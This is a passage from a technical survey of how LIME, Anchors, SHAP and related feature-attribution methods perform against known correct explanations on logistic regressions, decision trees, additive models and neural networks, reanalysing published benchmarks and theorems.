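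People may use explanations differently from simulated users, so the researchers also recruited 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students predicted a model's output on new cases after one explanation and again after two, and could answer "I don't know". On the income data, their precision after one explanation was 100% with Anchors and 68.3% with LIME, but after two it was 87.4% with Anchors and 89.9% with LIME. On the reoffending data, their precision after one explanation was 97.8% with Anchors and 98.1% with LIME, but after two it was 95.8% with Anchors and 72.9% with LIME.

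The students made predictions more often with LIME in all four comparisons, and took longer over each prediction. With one explanation of the income model, they averaged 28.5 seconds per prediction with LIME and 13 with Anchors. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors. The results support the claims that rules are quicker to apply and that they more often stop people from predicting where an explanation doesn't hold. They give weaker evidence that rules always make people more accurate.

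### From a ranking to a rule

LIME is better at ranking words by contribution because its coefficients estimate those contributions. Predictions made from a single explanation are more precise with Anchors, because it accepts only rules whose estimated precision is high enough, and each rule shows where it applies. For a logistic regression on text, though, a good ranking contains most of the information needed to build a good rule.

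Suppose the classifier uses plain TF-IDF values, the prediction is positive and no word occurs twice. Each word's contribution is then its weight times its inverse document frequency. When words are deleted at random, no rule of a given length is more precise than the one containing the words with the largest contributions. So if LIME ranks the words correctly and some valid anchor has n words, LIME's top n words are also a valid anchor and at least as precise. Where Lopardo and Garreau found that LIME picked the right words and Anchors picked others, LIME's words would probably also have passed Anchors' precision test, at least in reviews with few repeated words.

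LIME does not determine how many of its top-ranked words to use, so in the comparison that number came from Anchors. A rule for the three-word model needs one word when the constant is −1 and three when it is −6, but LIME ranks the words in the same order in both cases. A user could find the number by adding words one at a time from the top of LIME's list until the rule's estimated precision reached 0.95. If the ranking is correct, this would give one of the shortest possible rules. It would also avoid the search among candidate words that made Anchors slow on long reviews.

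Repeated words complicate this procedure, because LIME scores all occurrences of a word together while a rule holds them one at a time.

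## LIME compared with known weights on tables of data

LIME agrees with the known weights less well on tables of data than on text. In the main study, its average rank correlation with the true contributions on logistic regressions was 0.50 in the preprint and 0.26 in the journal version, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the shortfall arises because the study measures the true contributions from zero, while LIME measures contributions from near the middle of the data. The rest probably has more to do with how the study handled categories than with LIME.

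### Three methods on 20 datasets

In the 2021 preprint, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a naive Bayes classifier on each of 20 public datasets. The naive Bayes classifier fits a normal curve to each feature within each class and treats the features as independent. The correct attribution for each feature is its term in the log-odds. For logistic regression, this term is w·x, the feature's weight times its value. For naive Bayes, it is the logarithm of how many times more likely the value is in one class than in the other.

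The experiment compared LIME with SHAP and local permutation importance. SHAP adds the features to a prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and fills in the features it hasn't added yet with values from background data. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows of the table and averages the resulting changes in the output.

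All three methods explained the log-odds. The researchers compared the absolute values of the scores, which show the size of each feature's effect but not its direction. They published a revised and extended version, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023). The average rank correlations in the two versions were as follows.

| Method | Logistic, 2021 | Logistic, 2023 | Naive Bayes, 2021 | Naive Bayes, 2023 |
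|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.497 | 0.258 | 0.552 | 0.137 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.212 | 0.401 | 0.228 |
| Permutation importance | 0.550 | 0.237 | 0.629 | 0.115 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between datasets. In the preprint, LIME scored 0.81 on logistic regressions for banknotes and breast cancer, but 0.09 on a personnel dataset and 0.05 on one about donors. SHAP scored −0.30 on insurance data, which means it tended to rank the features in reverse. With naive Bayes, LIME scored −0.26 on Spambase, a collection of emails.

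The scores also varied between rows of the same table. On the census data in the journal version, LIME's rank correlations ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest. An average near zero can therefore come from a mix of very good and very bad explanations. Rahnama and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP need a way to withhold explanations that are likely to be wrong.

The journal version added linear regressions on 20 more datasets. LIME averaged 0.885 on these, compared with 0.920 for SHAP and 0.677 for permutation importance. Rahnama and colleagues expected an accurate method to average above 0.7. LIME did so on all 20 linear regressions but on only five of the 20 logistic regressions. The researchers concluded that nobody should trust these methods in their current state for high-stakes classification.

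### Why the scores fell between versions

This conclusion depends on the lower scores in the journal version, and almost all of the drop comes from datasets with categories, such as a person's occupation. Six of the 20 datasets contain only numbers. These are the average logistic regression results for those six and for the other 14.

| Method | Numbers only, 2021 | Numbers only, 2023 | With categories, 2021 | With categories, 2023 |
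|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Permutation importance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

On each of the six datasets without categorical features, permutation importance has the same score to three decimals in both versions. On the Titanic data, which has two categorical features, its score fell from 0.740 to −0.043 and LIME's fell from 0.779 to −0.017, most likely because the researchers changed how they processed categories. They also switched from always explaining the class labelled one to explaining the class that the model predicted. But in a logistic regression with two classes, this only reverses the sign of every feature's score without changing its absolute value.

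Categorical features don't always lower scores this much. Rahnama and colleagues started with artificial data that had 40 numerical features and made more and more of them categorical. The scores of LIME and SHAP on logistic regressions fell only slightly.

They suggest that the methods fail on classifiers because LIME and SHAP fit linear surrogates to probabilities. But in this study the methods explained log-odds, which are as linear as the output of a linear regression. On the datasets without categories, LIME also averaged nearly as high for logistic regression (0.84) as for linear regression (0.885).

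The results also don't fit well with the paper's claim that some low scores come from classifiers that predict poorly. LIME scored 0.695 on the least accurate logistic regression, which was right 66% of the time on the Haberman data about cancer surgery. It scored −0.005 on the one for employee attrition, which was always right.

### Three ways to compare scores

How the methods rank depends on how testers measure the similarity between an explanation and the true contributions of the features. Suppose the true contributions of three features are (3, 2, 1). One explanation gives (8, 1, 0) and another gives (2, 3, 1).

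| Measure | (8, 1, 0) | (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Euclidean distance | 5.2 | 1.4 |

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the features, so it rates (8, 1, 0) higher. Cosine similarity compares the proportions between the scores and ignores their overall size, so (6, 4, 2) would get a perfect 1. Euclidean distance also depends on the size of the scores, and a smaller distance is better. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance both rate (2, 3, 1) higher, although it puts the wrong feature first.

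Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation because people usually see explanations as ranked lists, and because scores from different methods may not be on the same scale. In the example they give, all three measures favour the better explanation, with distances of 0.179 and 0.335, although they say the other two measures favour the worse one.

Here are the averages for logistic regression in both versions. The researchers converted distances into similarities, so a higher number is always better.

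| Measure | Year | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 2021 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Cosine similarity | 2021 | 0.702 | 0.598 | 0.646 |
| Distance, as a similarity | 2021 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Rank correlation | 2023 | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Cosine similarity | 2023 | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| Distance, as a similarity | 2023 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |

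In the preprint, permutation importance scored best on rank correlation, and LIME scored best on cosine and distance. Another table in the preprint swaps the labels of those last two measures, but LIME leads on both either way. In the journal version, the best method on every measure differs from the one in the preprint. A significance test on the journal's rank correlations found no reliable difference between the three methods on logistic regression (p = 0.83).

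The journal's cosine figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. They include an average of −0.342 for permutation importance on linear regression, and cosine similarity can't be negative if all the scores are absolute values, so Rahnama and colleagues seem to have kept the signs in at least that calculation. Keeping them would lower the similarity for permutation importance in particular, because its formula gives a negative score to a feature that raises the output.

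### Where the answer key puts zero

In the logistic regression, a feature's known contribution is w·x, its weight times its value, which uses a baseline of zero. LIME's baseline for tables is close to the feature's mean. On a linear model, SHAP gives w·(x − mean) if its background data have the same mean. Permutation importance gives w·(mean − x), which has the same absolute value as the SHAP result.

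This difference alone can reverse a ranking, as it did for "delicious" and "cheap". The conflict disappears if the researchers subtract each feature's mean before training.

If the baseline matters, the methods should score best when zero coincides with their baseline. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues unintentionally tested this when they compared three ways of preparing numerical features. Standardising puts zero at the mean, robust scaling puts it at the median, and min-max scaling puts it at the lowest value. Their rank correlations, averaged over the six datasets without categories, are as follows.

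| Method | Zero at the mean | Zero at the median | Zero at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Permutation importance | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

LIME and permutation importance did best with zero at the mean, as expected, and much worse with zero at the minimum. On the Haberman data, LIME's rank correlation was 0.74 with zero at the mean, 0.36 with zero at the median, and −0.22 with zero at the minimum. The classifiers were almost equally accurate under all three preparations.

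SHAP scored 0.967 with zero at the median and 0.883 with zero at the minimum, but only 0.244 with zero at the mean. LIME scored 0.142, −0.141 and 0.606 in the same three cases. SHAP's pattern is different from LIME's, but it would also make sense if SHAP's background data, which the preprint doesn't name, were close to the median. Most Spambase features record how often particular words occur, and most of those words are absent from a typical email, so their median is usually the same as their minimum.

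The baseline also helps explain why data preparation mattered for logistic regression but hardly at all for naive Bayes, a question the preprint leaves open. The naive Bayes answer depends on where a value lies relative to the averages of the two classes. Shifting every value in a column shifts those averages too, so the answer stays the same. Under the three preparations, permutation importance averaged between 0.626 and 0.629 on naive Bayes and SHAP between 0.401 and 0.414. LIME varied more, from 0.552 to 0.641, and most of its increase came from Spambase. The journal version supports this explanation less well, since LIME's averages there varied more for naive Bayes than for logistic regression.

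Categories remain a problem even after standardising, because the answer key still measures their columns of zeros and ones from zero. In a table with many categories, most columns are zero for any one person, and a method that measures from the mean disagrees with the answer key on each of those columns that has a nonzero weight. This disagreement may explain why LIME scored lower in the preprint on datasets with categories, but it can't explain why the score fell further, to 0.01, in the journal version, which used the same answer key.

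The baseline doesn't account for all of the disagreement on numerical data either. With standardised features and two classes, the formula for permutation importance should match the answer key almost exactly, yet the method scored only 0.593 on the Pima Indians diabetes data. LIME rounds values to bins, which would lower its score somewhat, but permutation importance does no rounding. The code therefore probably differed from the published formulas.

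### OpenXAI and the weights as the answer

OpenXAI, a public benchmark from 2022, trains a logistic regression and treats the model's weights as the correct explanation of every input.

OpenXAI compares the top k features of an explanation with the k largest weights in several ways. Suppose the largest weights belong to income and then age, and an explanation lists age and then income, with positive signs in both cases. For k = 2, feature agreement is 1 because both lists contain the same features, and sign agreement is 1 because the signs also match. Rank agreement is 0 because neither feature is in the right position. Signed rank agreement is also 0 because it requires both the correct position and the correct sign. OpenXAI combines the results for all values of k into one score. It also reports the rank correlation over all features and the share of feature pairs in the correct order.

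LIME did almost perfectly by these standards. The rank correlations for four of the datasets compare LIME with SHAP and random scores.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima Indians (diabetes) | 1.000 | 0.048 | −0.047 |
| German Credit | 0.998 | −0.053 | −0.010 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.995 | 0.384 | −0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.986 | 0.469 | 0.002 |

Much of this success comes from LIME's settings. OpenXAI turned off the bins and had LIME draw 1,000 copies close to the input. In such a small region, the probability changes almost in a straight line. LIME estimates the slope for each feature, which is proportional to that feature's weight in the answer key.

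SHAP reports contributions, which score about the same as random numbers against this answer key on two of the datasets. When Rahnama and colleagues used contributions as the answer key on the Pima Indians data, SHAP scored 0.863 and LIME 0.841. The two studies trained separate models and used different settings, but the choice of answer key probably explains most of the difference in SHAP's results.

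### The objection to a fixed answer

Rahnama and colleagues criticised OpenXAI for judging explanations of individual predictions against a single description of the whole model. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, using a linear model with two features weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The reference explanation is (0.7, 0.3) for every input, but each feature's contribution to the prediction changes with the input.

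| Input | Fixed answer | Contributions from zero |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| (1, 5) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0.3 |

A method that ignored the input and always returned the weights would score perfectly on all three inputs. The correct contributions rank the second feature first for (1, 5) and (0, 1), so a method that returned them would be scored as wrong on both.

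The fixed answer is correct for this model. Raising the first feature by one unit adds 0.7 to the output for every input, so a method that reports slopes should always give the same explanation. But a local explanation is meant to reflect differences between inputs, and a test with the same answer for every input can't show whether a method does this.

Rawal and colleagues also object that OpenXAI's agreement measures are too coarse. Any explanation that gives two positive scores, with the first larger, gets the same marks, whether the scores are (0.51, 0.49) or (0.99, 0.01). The marks also stay the same if the model's weights change to 0.99 and 0.01, or to 0.02 and 0.01. They conclude that the measures fail to take account of the model. This is too strong, because the measures do depend on the model, though only on the order and signs of its weights. Swapping the two weights would reverse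 the correct ranking.

Contributions depend on both the input and the model, so using them as the answer key avoids the problem of a fixed answer. However, a ranking still ignores the proportions between scores. For the input (1, 1), rank correlation gives (0.99, 0.01) a perfect score, whereas cosine similarity gives it 0.92. Testers who care about those proportions therefore need a second measure.

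Rawal and colleagues also require that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs not affect an explanation's score. Contributions meet this requirement too, because testers calculate them from the weights and the actual input.

### Scoring by nearest neighbours

For models whose feature weights can't be read directly, Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a measure that scores an explanation by how well the features it lists predict the model's output.

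1. Take the n features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation.
2. Using only those features, find the k rows of the dataset closest to the input.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those rows.
4. Repeat this for every input, with the features from that input's own explanation, and report the share of correct predictions.

They illustrate it with four clusters of points centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts 1 if the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For an input at (2, 2), the nearest points by the first feature almost all have the same prediction, so an explanation that names this feature scores about 1. The nearest points by the second feature come from both classes, so an explanation that names the second feature scores about 0.5.

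Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on ten models that based their decisions on a protected attribute such as sex or race. Earlier researchers had designed these models so that LIME or SHAP would identify a harmless feature as important instead. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten models. A measure based on changing the important features failed on three of the ten, and one based on changing the unimportant features failed on seven.

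AXE is less suitable as a replacement for known weights. If a dataset contains an exact copy of an important feature and the model gives the copy a weight of zero, an explanation that names the copy scores as well as one that names the original. AXE also ignores signs, so reversing every sign in an explanation doesn't change the score.

AXE can also miss differences between the weights. In the three-word model with a constant of −1, where any one word determines the label, an explanation of the full review that puts "cheap" first would score as well as one that puts "delicious" first, if the dataset has enough reviews with each word.

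## What a result on a logistic regression shows about complex models

People can read a logistic regression's weights directly, so a result from testing LIME or Anchors on one matters mainly for what it implies about models that people can't read. Failures carry over to those models better than successes do. A method that misdescribes a logistic regression will also misdescribe any neural network that computes the same function. But a method that describes a logistic regression correctly may still fail when features interact or when the model behaves differently in different regions, as LIME does on some very small models of this kind.

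### The argument from failure

Garreau and von Luxburg argue against trusting a method that fails on a linear model. Applied to logistic regression, their argument has three premises.

1. Anyone can work out the correct explanation of a logistic regression's output from its weights.
2. The method gives a different explanation.
3. A method that fails on such a simple model has not earned trust on a harder one.

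The conclusion is that nobody should trust the method on complex models without separate evidence.

Premise 3 is supported by the fact that LIME and Anchors use only a classifier's outputs. If a neural network computes the same function as a logistic regression, each method will make the same errors on both models. A failure on the logistic regression therefore refutes the claim that the method can explain any classifier. It doesn't show how often the method fails on real networks, most of which compute different functions.

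Premise 1 is easier to dispute, because the answer the tester expects may be wrong. In the three-word model with a constant of −1, {cheap} is a correct anchor, but a tester who checks it against the word with the largest weight will record a failure.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, require an explanation method to return the model itself whenever the model has the same form as the explanation. They tested this with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. The version of LIME they analyse sets features to zero instead of using bins. It returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value, not the weight alone, and they recommend other methods for continuous data. But this product is the feature's contribution measured from zero. The experiment shows that LIME doesn't report slopes, which is a problem only for users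 who want slopes.

Anyone who defends a method by saying it answers a different question has to say which question, and the method then has to pass a test on it. This defense doesn't cover every failure. LIME's bins can put two features in the wrong order by both weight and contribution, and the Anchors program occasionally includes a word with a weight of zero. Both are errors under any reasonable answer key, but how much they matter on complex models is a separate question.

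### The argument from success

The opposite argument also has three premises.

1. The method gives the correct explanation of a logistic regression.
2. It treats every classifier in the same way.
3. Whatever made it succeed on the logistic regression is also true of complex models.

The conclusion is that people can trust the method on complex models.

LIME's results on text mostly support premise 1, and premise 2 is true by design, but premise 3 is weak. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe the guarantees for linear models as "reassuring sanity checks" that do not cover the complex models for which people most need explanations. Logistic regression differs from those models in three ways that could help an explanation method succeed: its log-odds have the same linear form as LIME's surrogate, they contain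 no interactions between features, and its weights are the same for every input.

### A model with the same form as the surrogate

Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

A theorem in the same paper limits how well any such explanation can fit. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple form can reach over all inputs. If an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For example, every straight line differs from x² by at least 0.125 somewhere between 0 and 1, so a linear explanation of x² that is accurate near one point can't be accurate over the whole range.

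If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem sets no limit, so a single explanation can be correct everywhere. This happens when LIME explains the log-odds of a logistic regression whose features are plain zeros and ones, which is why the surrogate fits the three-word model exactly. The theorem covers at least the version of LIME that sets features to zero, but not Anchors, because Han and colleagues analyse only methods that score features.

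On a neural network with three hidden layers, LIME was among the best methods at identifying unimportant features when the test set those features to zero. Methods based on gradients, which measure the slope of the output at the input, did better when the test added small random changes. A method's score on a complex model therefore depends partly on whether the test alters inputs the same way the method does.

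### Two features that matter only together

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. No logistic regression can reproduce these labels. The log-odds would have to be above zero with either feature alone, so w₀ + w₁ and w₀ + w₂ would both be positive, and so would their sum, 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂. The log-odds would also have to be below zero with neither feature and with both, so w₀ and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ would both be negative. But these two have the same sum, which can't be both positive and negative.

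For the input (1, 0), LIME uses four kinds of altered copy, which it draws equally often if zeros and ones are equally common in the training data. The table uses the default kernel width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, √(0.75d).

| Copy | Classifier's output | Weight of the copy | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the input | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
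| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

If all the copies had equal weight, LIME would give both features a score of 0, because the average output is 0.5 whether or not a copy keeps a given feature's value. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they completely determine the output.

Each feature gets a score of about 0.17 with the weights in the table and 0.22 with the slightly narrower default in LIME's source file. These scores come entirely from the extra weight on copies close to the input.

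The surrogate describes the classifier poorly at either width. In the table, its lowest prediction is 0.32, for (0, 1), where the classifier outputs 1. The surrogate accounts for only about 5% of the weighted variation in the outputs. A user would see that something is wrong by checking the fit, but not from the scores alone.

Anchors handles this example correctly. The precision is 0.5 when it fixes neither feature or only one, and 1 when it fixes both, so it returns both. Its search could still have trouble in a larger model of this kind. Neither feature raises the precision on its own, so a third feature with a small individual effect would score higher than either in the first round, and a search that keeps one candidate per round would start with the wrong feature.

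A logistic regression doesn't expose this weakness. If each of its features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, every feature in the best pair has at least as high a precision on its own as any feature outside the pair.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues more generally that scoring each feature separately fails even on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. A single score for both features would suit the two-feature classifier well.

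### LIME on a decision tree

Decision trees are full of interactions, because each test determines which features matter next. Garreau and von Luxburg report that LIME produces artefacts on trees that may mislead users, and they use their theory to explain them. When the kernel is wide and each feature has p bins, a feature's score is

p/(p − 1) × (average output in the input's bin − average output over all copies)

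A small tree shows what can go wrong. It has three features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10 and cut into four bins:

- If x₁ is above 0, the output is 1 when x₂ is above 0, and 0 otherwise.
- If x₁ is 0 or below, the output is 1 when x₃ is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

When all three input values are 3, the tree tests x₁ and then x₂, and outputs 1 without using x₃. The average output is 0.5 over all copies and 0.75 over copies with x₂ in the input's bin, so x₂ gets a score of 4/3 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.33. But x₃ also gets 0.33, because it decides the output for the half of the copies in which x₁ is 0 or below. The score for x₁ is 0, even though the tree tests it first, because the average is also 0.5 over copies with x₁ in the input's bin. With the default kernel width from the same paper, the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0, 0.35 and 0.31.

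The score of zero for x₁ is defensible, because changing x₁ alone would leave the output at 1. The score for x₃ is harder to defend as a local explanation, because changing x₃ alone wouldn't affect this prediction either. That score reflects what the tree does on other inputs. This problem can't arise in the log-odds of a logistic regression, where a feature has the same effect whatever the values of the other features.

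Anchors could also include x₃ in its rule here, but with better reason, because fixing x₂ and x₃ in their bins guarantees an output of 1 whatever x₁ is, just as fixing x₁ and x₂ does. Both rules are correct anchors, although only one follows the path the tree took.

### Explanations that hold only nearby

Giving less weight to copies with x₁ at 0 or below would reduce the score for x₃, so on a complex model the kernel width helps determine whether the explanation is right. A logistic regression can't show whether the width is well chosen, because on tabular data the width cancels out of LIME's scores for a linear model. A test on a logistic regression therefore does little to check whether an explanation is local.

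The type of altered copy can matter as much as its distance from the input. Han and colleagues note that a method which only switches features between their actual value and zero can miss a wave-shaped effect. Suppose a model computes sin(πx) and the input is x = 1. The output is 0 both at x = 1 and when the method sets x to zero, so the feature gets a score of zero. But moving x to 1.5 changes the output to −1. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output unless the feature's weight or value is already zero.

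### Anchors on neural networks

The best evidence that a result on a linear model can carry over to a complex one comes from Lopardo and colleagues. For linear text classifiers, their theory predicts that Anchors adds words in order of weight times rarity. A neural network has no such weights, but they reasoned that it is roughly linear near any one input. They therefore replaced each weight with a partial derivative, which measures how fast the output changes as one word's TF-IDF value changes.

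They trained networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on the three collections of reviews and reached an accuracy of around 90%. They then measured how much the anchors overlapped with the new ranking, as they had for logistic regression. The table gives the average overlap for all positive predictions, with logistic regression in the first row.

| Classifier | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
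| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Restaurants, the overlap on networks is about as high as on logistic regression, and for the other two collections it is clearly higher. As with logistic regression, the overlap is mostly higher for less confident predictions. For predictions with a probability below 0.75, it was between 0.68 and 0.83 on the networks with 3 and 10 layers. Lopardo and colleagues call this "a near match", which overstates the overlap at the lower figures.

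They attribute the effect of confidence to ties between short rules, as they did for logistic regression. That may be true within each network, but it doesn't explain why all three networks scored above the logistic regression on Yelp and IMDB. Chance overlap from longer anchors might account for part of the difference.

These results show that a theory derived from linear models can predict much of what Anchors returns for some neural networks, but not that the anchors describe those networks correctly. The ranking by derivatives is a local approximation and can miss interactions between features. For instance, in the classifier that requires exactly one of two features, a derivative describes only what happens when one feature changes and the other stays fixed.

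Local linearity is also a little strained as an explanation. Anchors replaces about half of the words outside the rule, so its altered copies are not very close to the original review. If a linear approximation still works at that distance, these networks were probably close to linear over a wide range. That would not be surprising, since they predict whether a review is positive and receive only TF-IDF values, which leave out word order. A language model that processes words in sequence is a much harder case. Lopardo and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for every differentiable classifier, but they call this a conjecture.

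### When scores cannot reveal nearby behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods, including SHAP, don't guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing when inferring from a feature's score how the model would respond to a change in that feature.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on some baseline data. It is linear, in the theorem's sense, if it gives each feature of an additive model a score that depends only on that feature's part of the model.

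If a model has a single feature, a complete method must give that feature a score equal to the output minus the average output. Suppose the output is 0.5 at the input and rises with the feature nearby. The average might be 0.2 if the outputs far from the input are low, which gives a score of 0.3, or 0.8 if they are high, which gives a score of −0.3. The model behaves identically near the input in both cases, so the user can't tell from the sign of the score whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output.

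The theorem needs a class of models that can behave one way near the input and another way further off, as neural networks can. A logistic regression lacks this flexibility, because its slope has the same sign everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly, but a slight departure from linearity can cause errors. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under certain baselines.

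The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete. In the two-feature example with equal weights, LIME's scores add up to 0, while a complete method's scores would have to add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The single-feature construction still works against LIME's default version for tables. LIME's score there is the average output in the input's bin minus the average output in the other bins, so changing the model in the other bins can reverse the score's sign. Anchors doesn't produce scores, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

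Bilodeau and colleagues also tested LIME on neural networks. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature, mostly for changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range. On simple tabular data, LIME and gradient methods could outperform SHAP. On images, every method did about as well as random guessing. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model many times to find out.

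### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues look at the problem from the side of someone who has only the prediction and its explanation. They ask how far the explanation narrows down the functions that the model might be computing. They call an explanation informative if the functions that remain possible are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than they were before. (The measure of this ability is called Rademacher complexity.)

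For a linear function, the prediction and the gradient at one point determine the whole function, so the gradient is highly informative. If the function deviates from a straight line by tiny but steep wiggles, the gradient at a point may reflect only the wiggle there, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is then no longer informative. A method that passes a test on exactly linear models can therefore fail on a model whose outputs are almost linear.

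The paper mentions LIME only as an approximation to the gradient, and its result doesn't carry over to LIME's default version for tables. That version compares average outputs, so wiggles that change every output by at most 0.01 change the score by at most 0.02. The wide range of copies that caused trouble on the decision tree is an advantage here.

An anchor with a precision below 1 is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. However many inputs a user has collected, a deep enough tree can isolate each one in a tiny region and give it any label without changing the anchor's precision. The anchor becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

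"Not informative" has a narrow meaning here. A user who knows a rule's precision is 0.95 can still expect about 95% of new inputs that satisfy it to get the same label, if they come from the distribution used to measure the precision. This is useful even if the model is a very deep tree. Günther and colleagues go too far when they call current local explanations "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. Their theorems do show that users learn much less about a model from an explanation when they know nothing else about the model. A tester who runs LIME or Anchors on a logistic regression knows the model's form from the start.

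### Checking explanations from outside

People affected by a complex model often can't inspect it or query it freely. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a company that screens job applicants and may have a motive to give misleading explanations. An auditor sees the decision and explanation for each applicant in a random sample, and wants to estimate how often the explanations misdescribe the decisions.

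In one framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. Anchors fits this description directly because its region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and its classifier always gives the same label. LIME fits more loosely because it gives a linear approximation but doesn't state where the approximation should hold.

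To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants in its region. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, and that a number of this order is also enough. If λ is 0.1, a sample of 1,000 applicants includes about 100 in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, the auditor needs 100 million applicants to find about 100.

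Regions can become this small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either misclassifies at least a sixth of the cases in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is less than one case in a billion.

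Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors auditable on tables with few features, because it looks for rules that cover many cases. They expect it to have the same difficulty with high-dimensional data such as images. This difficulty applies to auditors who must rely on a sample of decisions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that auditors with more access to the model might overcome it. On a logistic regression, it need not arise even for auditors who only have a sample, because a single linear explanation can cover the whole population, which makes λ equal to 1.

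## Tests with known answers on models that are not linear

Researchers have built several kinds of nonlinear model for which the correct explanation is known. LIME often scores poorly on them, although some of the low scores occur because the answer key measures something LIME doesn't report. Most of these tests leave out Anchors.

### Additive models with curves and joint terms

The smallest change that makes a logistic regression nonlinear is to keep the sum but let its terms be curved functions of one feature or joint functions of several. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) studied such models in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, and Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) is a shorter version, titled *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* For example, x₁² is a curved term, and x₂x₃ is a joint term because the effect of x₂ depends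 on x₃. The value of a term on a given input is its true contribution, just as w·x is in a logistic regression.

LIME gives one score per feature, so no single score corresponds to a joint term. Carmichael and Scheirer use a procedure they call MatchEffects to pair terms with scores.

1. Link a term of the model to a score in the explanation whenever they share a feature.
2. Put all terms and scores that are linked, directly or through others, into one group.
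3. In each group, compare the sum of the terms with the sum of the scores.

Suppose the model is x₁ + 4x₂x₃ and all three features are 1, so the true contributions are 1 and 4. Scores of 1, 3 and 1 are correct, and so are scores of 1, 6 and −2, because in both cases the scores for x₂ and x₃ add up to 4. This leniency is reasonable, since there is no single right way to divide a joint term, but it increases with the size of the groups. In a model with the terms x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, all three features fall into one group and only the total of their scores matters. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the features of linked terms and scores overlap. This figure is 1 if every term has a single feature, and 0.75 for x₁ + 4x₂x₃.

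They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. The error of every method grew with the number of features, the number of joint terms and the number of features in a joint term. For LIME, the trend with the number of features is unreliable, because LIME explained only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It typically failed when its altered copies fell where the formula has no value. With many features it succeeded only on the simpler formulas, so its error appeared to fall.

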